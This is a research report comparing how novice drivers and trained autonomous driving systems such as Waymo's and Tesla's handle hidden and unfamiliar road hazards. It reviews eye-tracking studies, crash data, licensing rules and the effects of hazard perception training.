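# How novice drivers and learned driving policies handle unseen hazards

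## Two kinds of unseen hazard and two kinds of learner

A road hazard is anything on or near the road that could cause a crash unless a driver slows, steers or stops in time. People learn to deal with hazards through lessons, supervised practice and, eventually, driving alone. Some vehicles are now driven by software that learned much of its skill from data, and in several American cities these vehicles carry paying passengers with nobody behind the wheel. Both new drivers and driving software meet hazards on the road that their limited preparation did not cover. How they cope bears on the wider machine learning question of how far people can trust a trained system in situations that its training data left out.

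### Hidden and unfamiliar hazards

The word "unseen" covers two problems. Suppose a driver passes a van parked at the kerb, and a child steps out from in front of it. The driver could not see the child, but could have inferred from the scene that someone might be there. This is a hidden hazard (the driving literature usually says "latent hazard"). Now suppose a driver rounds a bend after a storm and sees water across the road for the first time. The driver has a clear view of the water, but no experience of how deep it tends to be or what it does to a car. This is an unfamiliar hazard, a kind that is missing or very rare in a driver's experience or in the software's training data. Robotaxis have met both kinds. A collision in Santa Monica involved a hidden pedestrian, and flooded roads led to a recall.

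A driver can handle one kind of hazard well and the other badly because they require different abilities. Passing the van safely takes a habit of slowing down wherever something large blocks the view of a place people may emerge from. Every driver has plenty of chances to form that habit because parked vans are common. Handling the flooded road takes knowledge that drivers rarely gain from ordinary driving, or the sense to stop without it. A taxi driver with thirty years in a dry city may slow for every van and still misjudge a flooded underpass, while a seventeen-year-old from a village that floods each winter may turn round at the first sight of water yet pass the van at full speed. Similarly, a driving system with fast sensors and many pedestrians in its training data may brake promptly once the child is visible but have no useful response to the water.

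A hazard can be both unfamiliar and partly hidden. A driver who meets floodwater for the first time, for example, can see the water but not how deep it is.

### Five steps in handling a hazard

Handling a hazard of either kind takes five steps, for people and software alike: anticipate, detect, judge, act, and learn afterwards.

Hazard anticipation means looking and preparing for a danger that has not yet appeared. This is possible because clues precede most hazards. TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, a report from a British transport research organisation, states that drivers with enough skill and experience can use these clues to predict hazards. For instance, a blocked footpath makes it likely that pedestrians will step into the road. Detection comes next, when the driver's eyes or the vehicle's sensors pick up the hazard itself.

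Judgement is the step of working out what the thing is, what it will do and how much it matters. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead, where detection alone would not be enough. The lanes past it may be physically clear, and a system that looked only for free space would drive through, when the better choice is to take another route or turn around. Action is the braking or steering that follows judgement.

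A crash can start at any of these steps, and the outcome alone seldom shows which. A car that hits the child may have detected her at once and braked as hard as the tyres allowed, but approached the van too fast several seconds earlier. A driver who sees the water and drives into it anyway has failed at judgement.

People and software differ most in how they learn after an event. A novice who has a near miss may remember it for life, but the lesson stays with that one person. Waymo describes a loop in which a program it calls the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records. The company generates better alternatives for those events, retrains the driving software on them and tests the result in simulation before release. One correction can then reach every vehicle. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*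 (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, describes a case from December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic signals and Waymo vehicles stopped in the road. The company has since updated them to handle dark signals better. But the update came after the failure, and this kind of loop can correct only what a person or program has noticed.

### The novice driver

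In this report, a novice driver is someone in their first months of driving alone, usually a teenager in the studies that follow. Crash risk is particularly high in those months, according to Weast's *Teenagers*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body.

Every US state now has some form of graduated licensing, which Weast divides into three stages. A learner first drives under supervision. After passing a road test, the learner receives an intermediate licence, which restricts driving in high-risk conditions, such as at night or with teenage passengers. The third stage is a full licence.

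*Summary of State Laws Addressing the Supervised Driving Requirement* lists 48 states, plus the District of Columbia, that require practice hours with an experienced driver in the first stage, although a few accept a driving course instead. The usual requirement is 50 hours, including ten at night. Iowa requires 20 hours before the intermediate licence and ten more before the full one, Maine requires 70, and Oregon requires 100 from anyone who skips driver education. Arkansas and Mississippi require none. Britain also sets no minimum number of lessons or hours, according to *Consultation launched on introducing a Minimum Learning Period*, a notice about a government consultation that closed on 31 March 2026.

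The content of those hours probably matters more than their number for handling unfamiliar hazards. Only Alaska, North Dakota, Pennsylvania and South Dakota require any practice in bad weather, so in most of the United States a teenager can satisfy the law without ever driving in heavy rain. Weast recommends at least 70 hours, but also cites research suggesting that the quality of practice matters more than the quantity, and that teenagers benefit from practicing in varied situations while still supervised.

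### The learned driving policy

A learned driving policy is software, trained on data, that maps sensor input to a planned path or to steering and speed. The simplest way to make one is behaviour cloning, which means training the policy to copy the recorded actions of expert drivers. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, state the objective compactly. Each training example pairs an observation x, what the sensors recorded, with a path y, what the expert then did. The model assigns a probability q(y | x; θ) to each possible path, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and training looks for the parameters that make the experts' actual paths most probable:

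θ* = argmax over θ of the average of log q(y | x; θ) across the recorded examples.

That expression has no term for crashes, rules or physics. The policy scores well by driving like the experts in the recorded scenes, so any caution it has must come from their driving.

"End-to-end" describes how engineers build a system rather than how they train it. A pure end-to-end policy is a single neural network that takes in raw sensor data and outputs driving commands. The older approach divided the work among separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, with many hand-written rules. An automated driving system (ADS) is everything that drives a vehicle, including any learned policy, rules and maps. Most of the interesting design choices now concern what to put around the learned policy.

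Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs a combined system, which its 2025 account describes as one large model with two input branches. A fast branch fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data. A slower branch, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare and complicated scenes such as the burning vehicle. Both feed a component that predicts what other road users will do and generates a path. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that the fast branch is needed for cases such as an object appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter" (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

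Waymo trains its whole model end to end, but the model is not a pure end-to-end system because it also produces explicit intermediate descriptions, such as objects and road layout, that other software can inspect. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes two further parts. Detailed maps serve as a "prior", a stored expectation of the road that the system combines with live sensor data. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls this layer AI-based too, so the learned parts and the rules are less separate than this description suggests.

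Tesla's approach is closer to end-to-end. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, describes the core of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a neural network that observes the road through eight cameras and learns to imitate high-quality human driving. The product is a Level 2 automation system, meaning that a human driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) also reports an upgraded reinforcement learning stage for rare cases, in which a policy learns from rewards and penalties instead of examples. By April 2026 Tesla was also running robotaxis without a supervising driver in Austin, Dallas and Houston. The dashboard does not describe the robotaxi software, but the quarterly update presents advances in the supervised product as steps towards unsupervised driving, which suggests that the two systems have much in common.

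The companies have a commercial interest in how people see this difference. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, and that Waymo had published its lessons to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut. Understanding AI finds the two designs more similar than the argument implies. Both rely on large learned models, so both raise the question of how those models behave outside their training data.

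Driverless vehicles get some help from people through remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise a vehicle or answer its questions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes this help as advice that the vehicle requests and may reject, and reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. With about 43 vehicles per agent, the staff could not drive the whole fleet continuously, but they could still advise it often. How often they do so is not public. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their vehicles receive remote help, and all seven declined to answer. Tesla did disclose that its remote staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. So when a robotaxi gets past an unfamiliar hazard, an outsider usually cannot tell how much the software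 contributed.

### Distribution shift and the limits on where a system drives

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Let s be a driving situation: the road, the weather, the other road users and what they are doing. Let p_train(s) be how often that situation occurs in the training data and p_use(s) how often it occurs on the road. Shift means that

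p_train(s) ≠ p_use(s) for at least some s.

Often training and use differ only in how common each situation is, as when a system trained mostly by day drives mostly at night. An unfamiliar hazard is the extreme case, where p_train(s) is zero or close to zero but p_use(s) is not. Filos and colleagues say a system should at least identify such a scene as novel and, ideally, recover without a catastrophic failure.

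A hidden hazard can exist without any distribution shift. Vans at the kerb may be just as common in the training data as on the road. But a van with a child behind it produces the same sensor input as a van with nobody behind it until the child moves, so the driver has to choose a speed that is sensible for both. More data can only teach a better response to the van, because the child would still be hidden.

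The formula applies to novices by analogy. Fifty hours of practice on familiar roads with a parent differ from driving alone on a wet night, but a teenager also brings knowledge from outside driving. For example, anyone who has waded across a stream has some idea of what moving water can do. Waymo is trying to supply similar general knowledge by using a model trained with Gemini.

Developers can narrow the gap by widening the training data or by restricting the conditions in which the system drives. Waymo (2026) built a simulator that can generate events almost impossible to record in quantity, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, but the company concedes that driverless operation reveals novel situations that simulation might miss. An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which an automated driving system is approved to drive. Under California's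 2026 rules, the state can shrink a company's domain by area, road type or weather when it finds a problem. The night and passenger limits on an intermediate licence restrict teenagers in much the same way, but those limits eventually expire whether or not the teenager has gained the missing experience.

A disengagement is a switch out of automated mode because the technology failed or because safety required a human to take over. It may happen when a system reaches its limits. California required companies testing automated vehicles to report disengagements yearly until April 2026.

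### The missing head-to-head test

No published study appears to have tested novice drivers and deployed automated driving systems on the same hazards. The closest work is *Intelligent Assessment and Training of Hazard Perception*, which proposes a four-step procedure, based on reinforcement learning, for training and assessing hazard perception in both human drivers and autonomous vehicles. A direct comparison would need a common measure of this kind and would then have to apply it to a group of new drivers and a working robotaxi.

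Any comparison therefore has to use different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test teenagers in a simulator or with video clips and record whether they respond to the clues. Outsiders rarely have that access to a commercial driving system, so they rely on tests of research models, reports to regulators and the companies' own crash figures. Tesla cautions that its fleet-wide comparisons do not show cause and effect because they do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. These conditions determine how often a driver meets an unfamiliar hazard. An eye-tracker can show whether a teenager glanced towards the front of the van, but the best public evidence that a robotaxi anticipated the pedestrian is usually its speed in the seconds before the pedestrian appeared.

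## What novice drivers miss, and the errors behind their crashes

Researchers study human hazard anticipation mainly by tracking drivers' eyes in simulators and on roads, testing people as they watch films of traffic, and searching crash reports for the errors that preceded the crashes. An eye-tracker records where a driver looked, but not how the driver interpreted what was there. A film test also records a judgement, but the person taking it has no car to control. Crash reports cover real driving, but someone has to infer the error afterwards, and the reports leave out hazards that drivers handled well.

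### Where novices look

*The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age* (Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues, 2003; journal version 2005) was one of the first direct comparisons. The researchers put 72 people in a simulator built around a real car, with three screens and a head-mounted eye-tracker. There were 24 novices aged 16 or 17 in their first six months of driving, 24 experienced drivers aged 19 to 29, and 24 experienced drivers aged 60 to 75. Each person drove through 16 risky scenes with ordinary roads in between. The researchers feared that drivers would become unusually watchful if a pedestrian or car emerged from a hiding place, so none ever did, and the eye-tracker recorded anticipation rather than reaction.

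One scene resembles the parked van example in the previous section. A truck stands on the right of a straight suburban street, immediately before a marked pedestrian crossing, and a vehicle is coming the other way. From a distance, the driver can see the truck and the crossing, but the truck hides anyone about to step out in front of it. From this, a driver can infer that a pedestrian would first appear at the truck's front left corner. An experienced driver who anticipates the hazard looks at that corner while approaching and passing the truck, but a novice who has not made the inference has no reason to look there, because nothing there is moving.

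Only 9.5% of the novices looked, against 28.6% of the 19- to 29-year-olds and 57.1% of the oldest group. Two, six and twelve drivers out of 21 would give those percentages, so the numbers are small, and the difference between the two younger groups was not statistically significant in this scene. The paper reports seven measures from six scenes:

| Scene, and the behaviour that counted as recognising the risk | Novices, 16–17 | Experienced, 19–29 | Experienced, 60–75 |
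|---|---|---|---|
| Truck parked before a crossing: looked at its front corner | 9.5% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Truck waiting to turn left in the next lane: looked past its edge | 4.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Driver turning left, facing a truck that is also turning left: looked past its edge | 13.6% | 35.0% | 70.0% |
| Car ahead turning right across a pedestrian's path: looked at the pedestrian | 42.9% | 52.4% | 89.5% |
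| Bend with a "stop ahead" sign: looked at the sign | 47.6% | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| Same bend: stopped at the stop line | 18.2% | 35.0% | 52.2% |
| Junction where a hedge hides the pavement: stopped at the stop line | 45.5% | 59.1% | 95.7% |

Overall, novices recognised the risk 25.8% of the time, compared with 40.1% for the 19- to 29-year-olds and 69.6% for the oldest group. Novices did worse than the 19- to 29-year-olds on all seven measures, which would happen by chance about once in 128 times if the two groups were alike and the measures independent. The measures were not fully independent because they came from the same drivers, but the three groups ranked in the same order in 12 of the 14 scenes with usable data.

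Nearly half of the novices looked at the pedestrian or the sign when it was in plain sight, but they did worst where a parked truck blocked the view. Most of the more experienced drivers, aged 19 to 29, also failed to check the corner of the truck.

Drivers who look more are not always safer. The oldest group looked most often, yet Pradhan and colleagues note that drivers of that age have about the same fatality rate as drivers aged 20 to 25. They suggest that older people look more to compensate for weaker eyesight and slower reactions. Glances also don't measure attention perfectly. *Effects of Cognitive, Simulator, and Real-World Training on Novice Driver Gaze Behaviour*, a 2026 study, distinguishes attention, which is mental, from gaze, which a camera can record. A driver may notice something without looking directly at it, although earlier research suggests that the eyes usually follow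 attention. Even a driver who looks at the truck's corner may hit the child if they don't slow down.

*Evaluation of PC-Based Novice Driver Risk Awareness* (Fisher, 2008), a report for the US road safety regulator, found that untrained novices recognised the risk about as often on real roads (39% of the time) as in the simulator (37%). Fisher also reports that drivers with long experience anticipated hazards in a simulator up to six times as often as new drivers did. The sixfold gap is between the oldest group and the novices at the parked truck, where the 19- to 29-year-olds anticipated the hazard three times as often as the novices.

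Fisher treats long glances away from the road as a separate failure. In a road study he describes, drivers did small tasks inside the car, and 46% of the inexperienced drivers looked away for longer than 2.5 seconds, compared with 13% of the experienced ones. For glances longer than three seconds, the figures were 29% and zero. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 40 metres in three seconds, so a teenager adjusting the radio can fail to see a pedestrian step out from behind a van, even if they know that vans hide pedestrians.

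### Video tests

Several countries make learners take a video test, usually called a hazard perception test, before they can drive alone. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026), written for the Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, describes two kinds of test.

In a timed hazard perception test, the candidate watches traffic from the driver's viewpoint and presses a button on noticing a developing hazard. Test designers set a scoring window that opens when the hazard first becomes identifiable and closes when a response would be too late to prevent a collision. The official British test divides this window into five parts and awards five points for a response in the first part, falling to one in the last. A response outside the window scores nothing. The test's weakness is that a button press does not show what the candidate was responding to,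 or whether a late press came from poor detection or a relaxed attitude to risk.

In the other kind of test, the film cuts to black just as the hazard begins to develop, and the candidate predicts what happens next. When researchers left a still picture on display instead, the test no longer separated novices from experienced drivers, probably because everyone then had time to search for the clues.

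Most studies find that experienced drivers do better than novices on both the timed and the prediction tests, but a 2019 comparison in Britain, Spain and China found a difference only on the prediction test. A 2021 British comparison found a difference on both, with the larger one on the timed test. Raftery and Wundersitz suspect that the timed test in the 2019 study was faulty. Novice and experienced groups are also hard to compare across studies, because some researchers count people with nearly eight years of driving as novices and others count people with one year as experienced.

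The introduction to *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* reports findings that seem to conflict with the eye-tracking results. In many video studies, young novices spotted the hazard about as quickly as experienced drivers but took longer to respond. This suggests a problem with judgement, whereas in the truck scene novices seemed not to look at all. The results probably differ because the hazards do. Videos used in button-press tests usually show something happening, and movement attracts anyone's eyes, but nothing ever appeared from behind the trucks in Pradhan's study. *Self-explaining roads*, a review, cites a study in which all drivers looked at conspicuous objects but only experienced drivers looked at inconspicuous ones that mattered for the driving task. *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* also cites evidence that experience helps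 more when a hazard is hidden but predictable.

Video tests are less useful for unfamiliar hazards. Real footage shows only what the camera car encountered, often in daylight. Computer-generated clips can show almost anything, but a learner could pass either kind of test without knowing anything about a hazard such as floodwater.

### The errors in crash reports

"Young novice drivers: careless or clueless?" (McKnight and McKnight, 2003) analysed written accounts of more than 2,000 crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 19 in two US states. Most of the non-fatal crashes came from ordinary errors, and only a small minority involved high speed or plainly risky behaviour. Fisher reports that failures to search ahead, to the side or behind contributed to 43% of crashes, failures of attention to 23%, and driving too fast for the conditions to 21%. Among the 16- and 17-year-olds, speeds above 70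 miles per hour were a factor in 1% of crashes and alcohol in 2%.

*Prevalence of teen driver errors leading to serious motor vehicle crashes* (2010), a study led by Allison Curry of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, used better evidence. Federal investigators had gone to the scenes of 5,470 serious crashes between 2005 and 2007 and assigned each one a single critical reason. Curry's team examined the 795 that involved drivers aged 15 to 18. A teenager's error was the critical reason in 75.8% of them. Of those errors, 46.3% were in recognition (such as poor scanning or distraction), 40.1% in decisions (such as following too closely), and 8.0% in performance (such as losing control).

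Claims Journal (2011) attributes 21% of the crashes caused by teenagers' errors to a lack of scanning, 21% to going too fast for the conditions and 20% to distraction. The figures for attention and speed are close to those of McKnight and McKnight, but the figure for scanning is half theirs. Much of that difference may arise because federal investigators had to choose one reason for each crash, while the McKnights looked for any behaviour that contributed.

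Neither classification isolates hazard anticipation. If a novice passes the parked van too fast and hits the child, an investigator could reasonably record excessive speed or poor scanning, when the underlying error was failing to expect anyone there. *HazAPP*, a 2026 trial protocol, attributes over 45% of novice crashes to failing to anticipate and respond to a hazard. That figure is close to the share of recognition errors in Curry's study. If it comes from there, it includes crashes by distracted drivers and so probably overstates the share due to failed anticipation.

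The speed category is also ambiguous. Drivers can go too fast for the conditions without breaking the speed limit, and Fisher specifically mentions curves and slippery surfaces. Some of these drivers knew the danger and accepted it, but others may never have felt a car slide, since only four states require any practice in bad weather. These crashes are probably the closest the reports come to recording unfamiliar hazards.

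Vehicle control errors account for the smallest share, at 8%. According to RAC Foundation research from Britain, novices learn to manage a car quickly and with little instruction, but develop judgement only by driving independently on real roads. Control errors may be somewhat more common than 8%, though, since a skid on a wet bend can be recorded as a speed error.

McKnight and McKnight found few differences between the errors of first-year drivers and those of more experienced teenagers. New drivers seem to make the same mistakes as other teenagers, only more often. But the police reports did not give licence dates, according to Fisher, so the analysis could not measure experience precisely.

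### The first months of driving alone

The clearest picture of how risk falls comes from licensing cohorts, which are groups of drivers whom researchers follow from the day they get their licences. Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2014), in *Young Driver Crash Rates in New Jersey by Driving Experience, Age*, linked licence and police crash records for 410,230 people who began driving alone between the ages of 17 and 20. In the first month there were 229 crashes per 10,000 drivers. The monthly rate fell to 169 after six months, 140 after a year and 98 after two years. The youngest starters began highest and fell fastest:

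| Month of driving alone | Started within a month of turning 17 | Started at 18 | Started at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 204 | 169 |
| 6 | 170 | 165 | 161 |
| 12 | 139 | 137 | 109 |
| 24 | 86 | 115 | 102 |

*Crashes per 10,000 drivers in that month.*

These rates are per driver, not per mile, so they reflect both skill and the amount of driving. The records also left out people who had moved out of the state, which would make the later rates look slightly too low.

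Moving to a full licence could interrupt the decline in crashes. New Jersey drivers can do so after a year. Those who moved in the first possible month had 158 crashes per 10,000 drivers that month, against 127 among those who kept the night and passenger restrictions. The rise came only in the month of the change, so the groups had not differed this way before. Curry and colleagues could not tell whether the newly unrestricted drivers drove more, drove in harder conditions or took more risks.

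Researchers in Virginia put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 teenagers and followed them from the learner's permit into independent driving. The teenagers were eight times more likely to have a crash or near-crash in their first three months of driving alone than in their last three months on a permit, according to MedlinePlus Magazine's *Keeping teens safe behind the wheel*. Yet Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license* reports that the rate of crashes and near-crashes did not decline over the first year of driving alone.

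The two sources count different things, since near-crashes are not reported to the police. Differences between drivers probably matter too. *Learning to Drive Safely* describes an earlier recording study of 42 novices over 18 months. About a third had few or no crashes and near-crashes, another third had many throughout, and the rest had a high rate for about six months, then quickly improved to nearly the level of the safest group. The smooth New Jersey curve is an average, and if those 42 people were typical, only about one novice in three improves that way. A small sample with a few more drivers from the persistently risky group could easily show no decline in the average rate.

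### Inexperience, age and risk-taking

New drivers are usually young, so a high crash rate in the first months of driving could come from inexperience or immaturity. Researchers can separate the two by comparing drivers of the same age with different amounts of experience, and drivers with the same experience who started at different ages.

In the New Jersey records, drivers who had just turned 18 and had a year's experience had 141 crashes per 10,000 drivers in a month, 33% fewer than the 212 for drivers of the same age in their first month. People who started at 20 had a first-month crash rate 34% lower than those who started as soon as they turned 17. On these figures, a year of driving experience lowered the crash rate about as much as being three years older, though the benefit of starting later had nearly disappeared by the sixth month.

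People choose when to get a licence, so drivers who start at different ages may also differ in other ways. Curry and colleagues point to evidence that poorer teenagers start later and have a higher crash risk, which could hide part of the benefit of starting older. A larger New Jersey study, *Comparison of older and younger novice driver crash rates* (2017), covered more than a million new drivers of all ages and again found effects of both age and experience. Those who started at 21 or older had much lower initial crash rates than the teenagers, and their rates fell less steeply, but they still crashed more than experienced drivers of their own age.

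*Crash and traffic violation rates before and after licensure* (Chapman, Masten and Browning, 2014) followed new California drivers aged 16 to 35. In most age groups, crashes peaked almost immediately after licensing. Among the 16- and 17-year-olds, however, traffic violations peaked at around age 18, long after crashes had begun to fall. If deliberate risk-taking caused most of the early crashes, crashes and violations should have peaked closer together. This evidence is only suggestive, since violations also depend on how much people drive and where the police are.

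The same study found sharper crash peaks in some older groups than among 16- and 17-year-olds, which fits poorly with the idea that maturity protects new drivers. Short preparation may be the reason, since between 67% and 81% of the novices aged 18 or over had held a learner's permit for less than six months.

The maturation explanation has a plausible mechanism. *A novel paradigm for identifying eye-tracking metrics associated with cognitive control*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, notes that scanning and attention errors may partly reflect frontal-lobe abilities that are still developing in adolescence. *Working Memory Development and Motor Vehicle Crashes in Young Drivers* found no association between years of driving and crashes among 84 young people, but it offers little evidence about the first six months of driving. Its participants averaged three and a half years' experience, so most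 were well past the period when crash risk falls fastest, and only 25 had crashed.

For hazard anticipation, the evidence favours experience over age as the explanation. Pradhan's groups differed in both, but *A hazard perception test for novice drivers* compared novices with experienced drivers of similar age. The novices responded to hazards more slowly, even after the researchers adjusted for age and simple reaction time.

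These studies suggest that gaining experience accounts for most of the early fall in crashes, and that younger drivers crash more at the start, especially those who begin at the minimum age. Risk-taking seems to explain less on average, though it may matter a good deal for the third of drivers in the recording study who were persistently risky. Nobody has yet established what the others learn. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics During the Early Months* (2011) observed that new drivers clearly learn a great deal in this period, but that what they learn was largely unknown.

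### Do hazard test scores predict crashes?

If poor anticipation causes crashes, people who do badly on hazard tests should crash more. Several large studies suggest that they do, although the link is modest.

*Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (2011) used police crash records to follow 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales. Those who had failed the hazard test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.63). Among men the figure was 2.5, while Raftery and Wundersitz report no increase among women. People who had failed the practical driving test at least four times had almost the same excess risk, at 1.79. Repeated failure on the hazard test may therefore reflect general difficulty in learning to drive, or trouble understanding the instructions, as much as poor anticipation.

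Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015) found in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* that Queensland drivers who scored below a pass mark were 25% more likely to crash in the following year (confidence interval 6% to 48%). The researchers had chosen the pass mark that best separated drivers who crashed from those who did not, which probably exaggerates the difference. A 25% increase is also of little use for predicting which individuals will crash. If 10 in every 100 people who passed had a crash, so would 12 or 13 in every 100 who failed.

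The British evidence is weaker still. In a survey that Raftery and Wundersitz describe, new drivers who had taken the hazard test reported 3% fewer relevant crashes in their first year than those who got their licences before Britain introduced it. Part of any benefit may come from delay, because people who fail the test must wait longer to drive alone.

One study, a Californian trial of hazard training covered in the next section, found no correlation between test scores, either before or after training, and police-reported crashes over the following year. The test asked people to click on danger spots in sequences of still photographs, so it may have measured something narrower than the video tests do.

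Newer work uses phone data, which accumulate faster than crash data. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) combined hazard tests with an app that recorded speeding, hard braking and distraction. Colorado Department of Transportation's *Predicting high-risk drivers* reports that the researchers found a link between test performance and driving risk. Hard braking is an ambiguous measure of anticipation, however, because a driver who brakes hard may have noticed the hazard late or may have avoided a crash that another driver would have had. The National Academies' report recommends checking the results against crash and citation records.

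## What hazard training changes in novice drivers

Hazard training clearly makes novice drivers better at looking where a hazard might appear. This should prevent some crashes if novices crash partly because they don't look there. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarises a 2015 review of 19 studies of hazard training for drivers under 21. Hazard perception improved in all 19, but none of the studies measured crashes. The few studies that have measured crashes since then have had much less encouraging results.

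### How RAPT works

The best-known course is Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), a computer program from Donald Fisher's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016) describes its development. In the earliest version, trainees dragged markers on a street plan to the places that could conceal a threat. Later versions show photographs taken every few seconds from the driver's seat as a car approaches and passes a hazard, and trainees click where they would look if they were driving.

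One sequence shows a truck parked just before a pedestrian crossing, much like the scene in Pradhan's simulator study. If a trainee clicks only on the road ahead and misses the hazard, the program shows the street from above to reveal how much of the crossing the truck hides, then runs the photographs again. Taylor, Masserang and colleagues tested a version in which trainees could go through this cycle up to five times, and getting a scene right once counted as "mastery" (*Long-Term Effects of Hazard Anticipation Training on Novice Drivers*). The feedback never marked the target on the photograph, so trainees had to work out where the hiding place in the overhead view would appear from the driver's seat.

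Taylor and colleagues attribute part of the program's success to these errors, citing earlier evidence that people learn well when training lets them make frequent mistakes. Ordinary driving rarely gives this kind of feedback. When a novice passes a parked truck without checking its corner, there is usually nobody there to hit.

In seven of the nine photographed scenes in the version that Thomas and colleagues used, something hides the hazard, such as a hedge, a bus or the crest of a hill. None of the scenes involves floodwater, ice or anything else that a new driver might never have met.

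### From the photographs to the road

A trainee could do well on the program's own test by remembering where to click, so researchers look for transfer, or improvement outside the training material. Near transfer is improvement in a trained type of scene at a new location, and far transfer is improvement in situations unlike those used in training.

In an experiment on open roads published in 2009, Anuj Pradhan, Fisher and two colleagues used an eye-tracker to compare 12 novices who had taken RAPT hazard training with 12 who had not. The trained drivers looked where the risk lay 64.4% of the time, and the untrained drivers 37.4%. According to Thomas and colleagues, the benefit appeared both in scenes that resembled the training and in scenes that did not.

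Taylor and colleagues then tested whether the effect would last. They recruited teenagers who had held a licence for about a month and randomly assigned them to RAPT or to a placebo, a pamphlet about road signs followed by a quiz. Everyone drove the same 13-mile route in Greenfield, Massachusetts, immediately after the training, and 28 of them drove it again six to twelve months later. The main results come from those 28, and the table compares them with the results of earlier RAPT experiments.

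| Where and when researchers tested the drivers | RAPT | Placebo or no training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, straight after training | 52.1% | 28.1% |
| Simulator, up to a week later (different drivers) | 57.7% | 35.4% |
| Open road, 12 drivers in each group | 64.4% | 37.4% |
| Greenfield route, straight after training | 65.8% | 47.3% |
| Greenfield route, about eight months later | 61.9% | 37.7% |

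*Share of potential hazards that drivers anticipated, judged by where they looked.*

The trained group kept its advantage across the two Greenfield drives, scoring 24 percentage points higher in scenes of a type the course had covered and 16 points higher in scenes that required the same general principles but were otherwise unlike the training. Experienced drivers aged 26 to 55 scored 81.6% on the same route, so about 40 minutes of training had closed roughly half the gap between novices and experienced drivers.

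The researchers could not find some of the original participants for the second drive. This probably didn't distort the comparison much, because the full groups had scored 67.3% and 51.0% on the first drive, close to the scores of those who returned. A bigger limitation is that each teenager wore an eye-tracker and drove with an instructor in the passenger seat and a researcher behind. The study shows what the trained drivers could do when they knew someone was watching, but they may not do the same when driving alone.

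The teenagers in the placebo group had driven for about eight months between the tests, yet they looked at no more of the hidden hazards than before. In New Jersey, new drivers' monthly crash rate fell by more than a quarter over their first six months of unsupervised driving. The placebo group had only 13 people, so its result could be chance, but it suggests that much of the early drop in crashes comes from something other than looking for hidden hazards more often.

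### When the danger is in plain sight

Hazard training may not help novice drivers with left turns. In countries that drive on the right, a driver turning left must cross oncoming traffic, and poor checking at these junctions is a common factor in serious teenage crashes. Researchers randomly assigned teenagers who had held a licence for no more than 180 days to RAPT or to no training, then had them turn left in a simulator. The other vehicles were in plain view, but the driver had to keep glancing at several places to follow them. The 18 trained teenagers improved on RAPT's own test, but at the junctions they made about as many errors in checking traffic and choosing gaps as the untrained group, and had about as many collisions.

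A study with 18 trained drivers can easily miss a moderate benefit. Still, the result fits what RAPT teaches. The program trains people to notice when an object blocks their view and to look at its edge. This helps with a truck, a hedge or a bend, which is probably why the training carried over to unfamiliar streets in Greenfield. Turning across visible traffic depends on repeated checks and on judging how fast a car is approaching, and RAPT's photographs give little practice in either.

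*Evaluation of a Training Intervention to Improve Novice Drivers' Hazard Mitigation* describes a course for left turns built by other researchers. In a video game, trainees choose not only where to look, as in RAPT, but also where to steer and when to slow down. The program then compares their choices with those of drivers aged 26 to 61 who had not crashed in ten years.

Floodwater would require a different kind of transfer, because a trained novice might look at the water sooner, but RAPT does not teach what to do about it. The far-transfer scenes in Greenfield were new examples of the hidden-hazard problem, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar hazards.

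### How long the learning lasts

The effects of other courses have not lasted as well as those of RAPT did in Greenfield. *Further down the road* (Horswill, Hill and colleagues, 2023) reviews the earlier studies. In one, two kinds of video exercise each improved novices' hazard perception, but a week later the improvement was still significant only in trainees who had done both. In another, trained novices still scanned video clips more widely after three to six months, but no longer did so on the road. A tablet course based on RAPT still had an effect at pedestrian crossings after six months, but not at four-way junctions or on turns.

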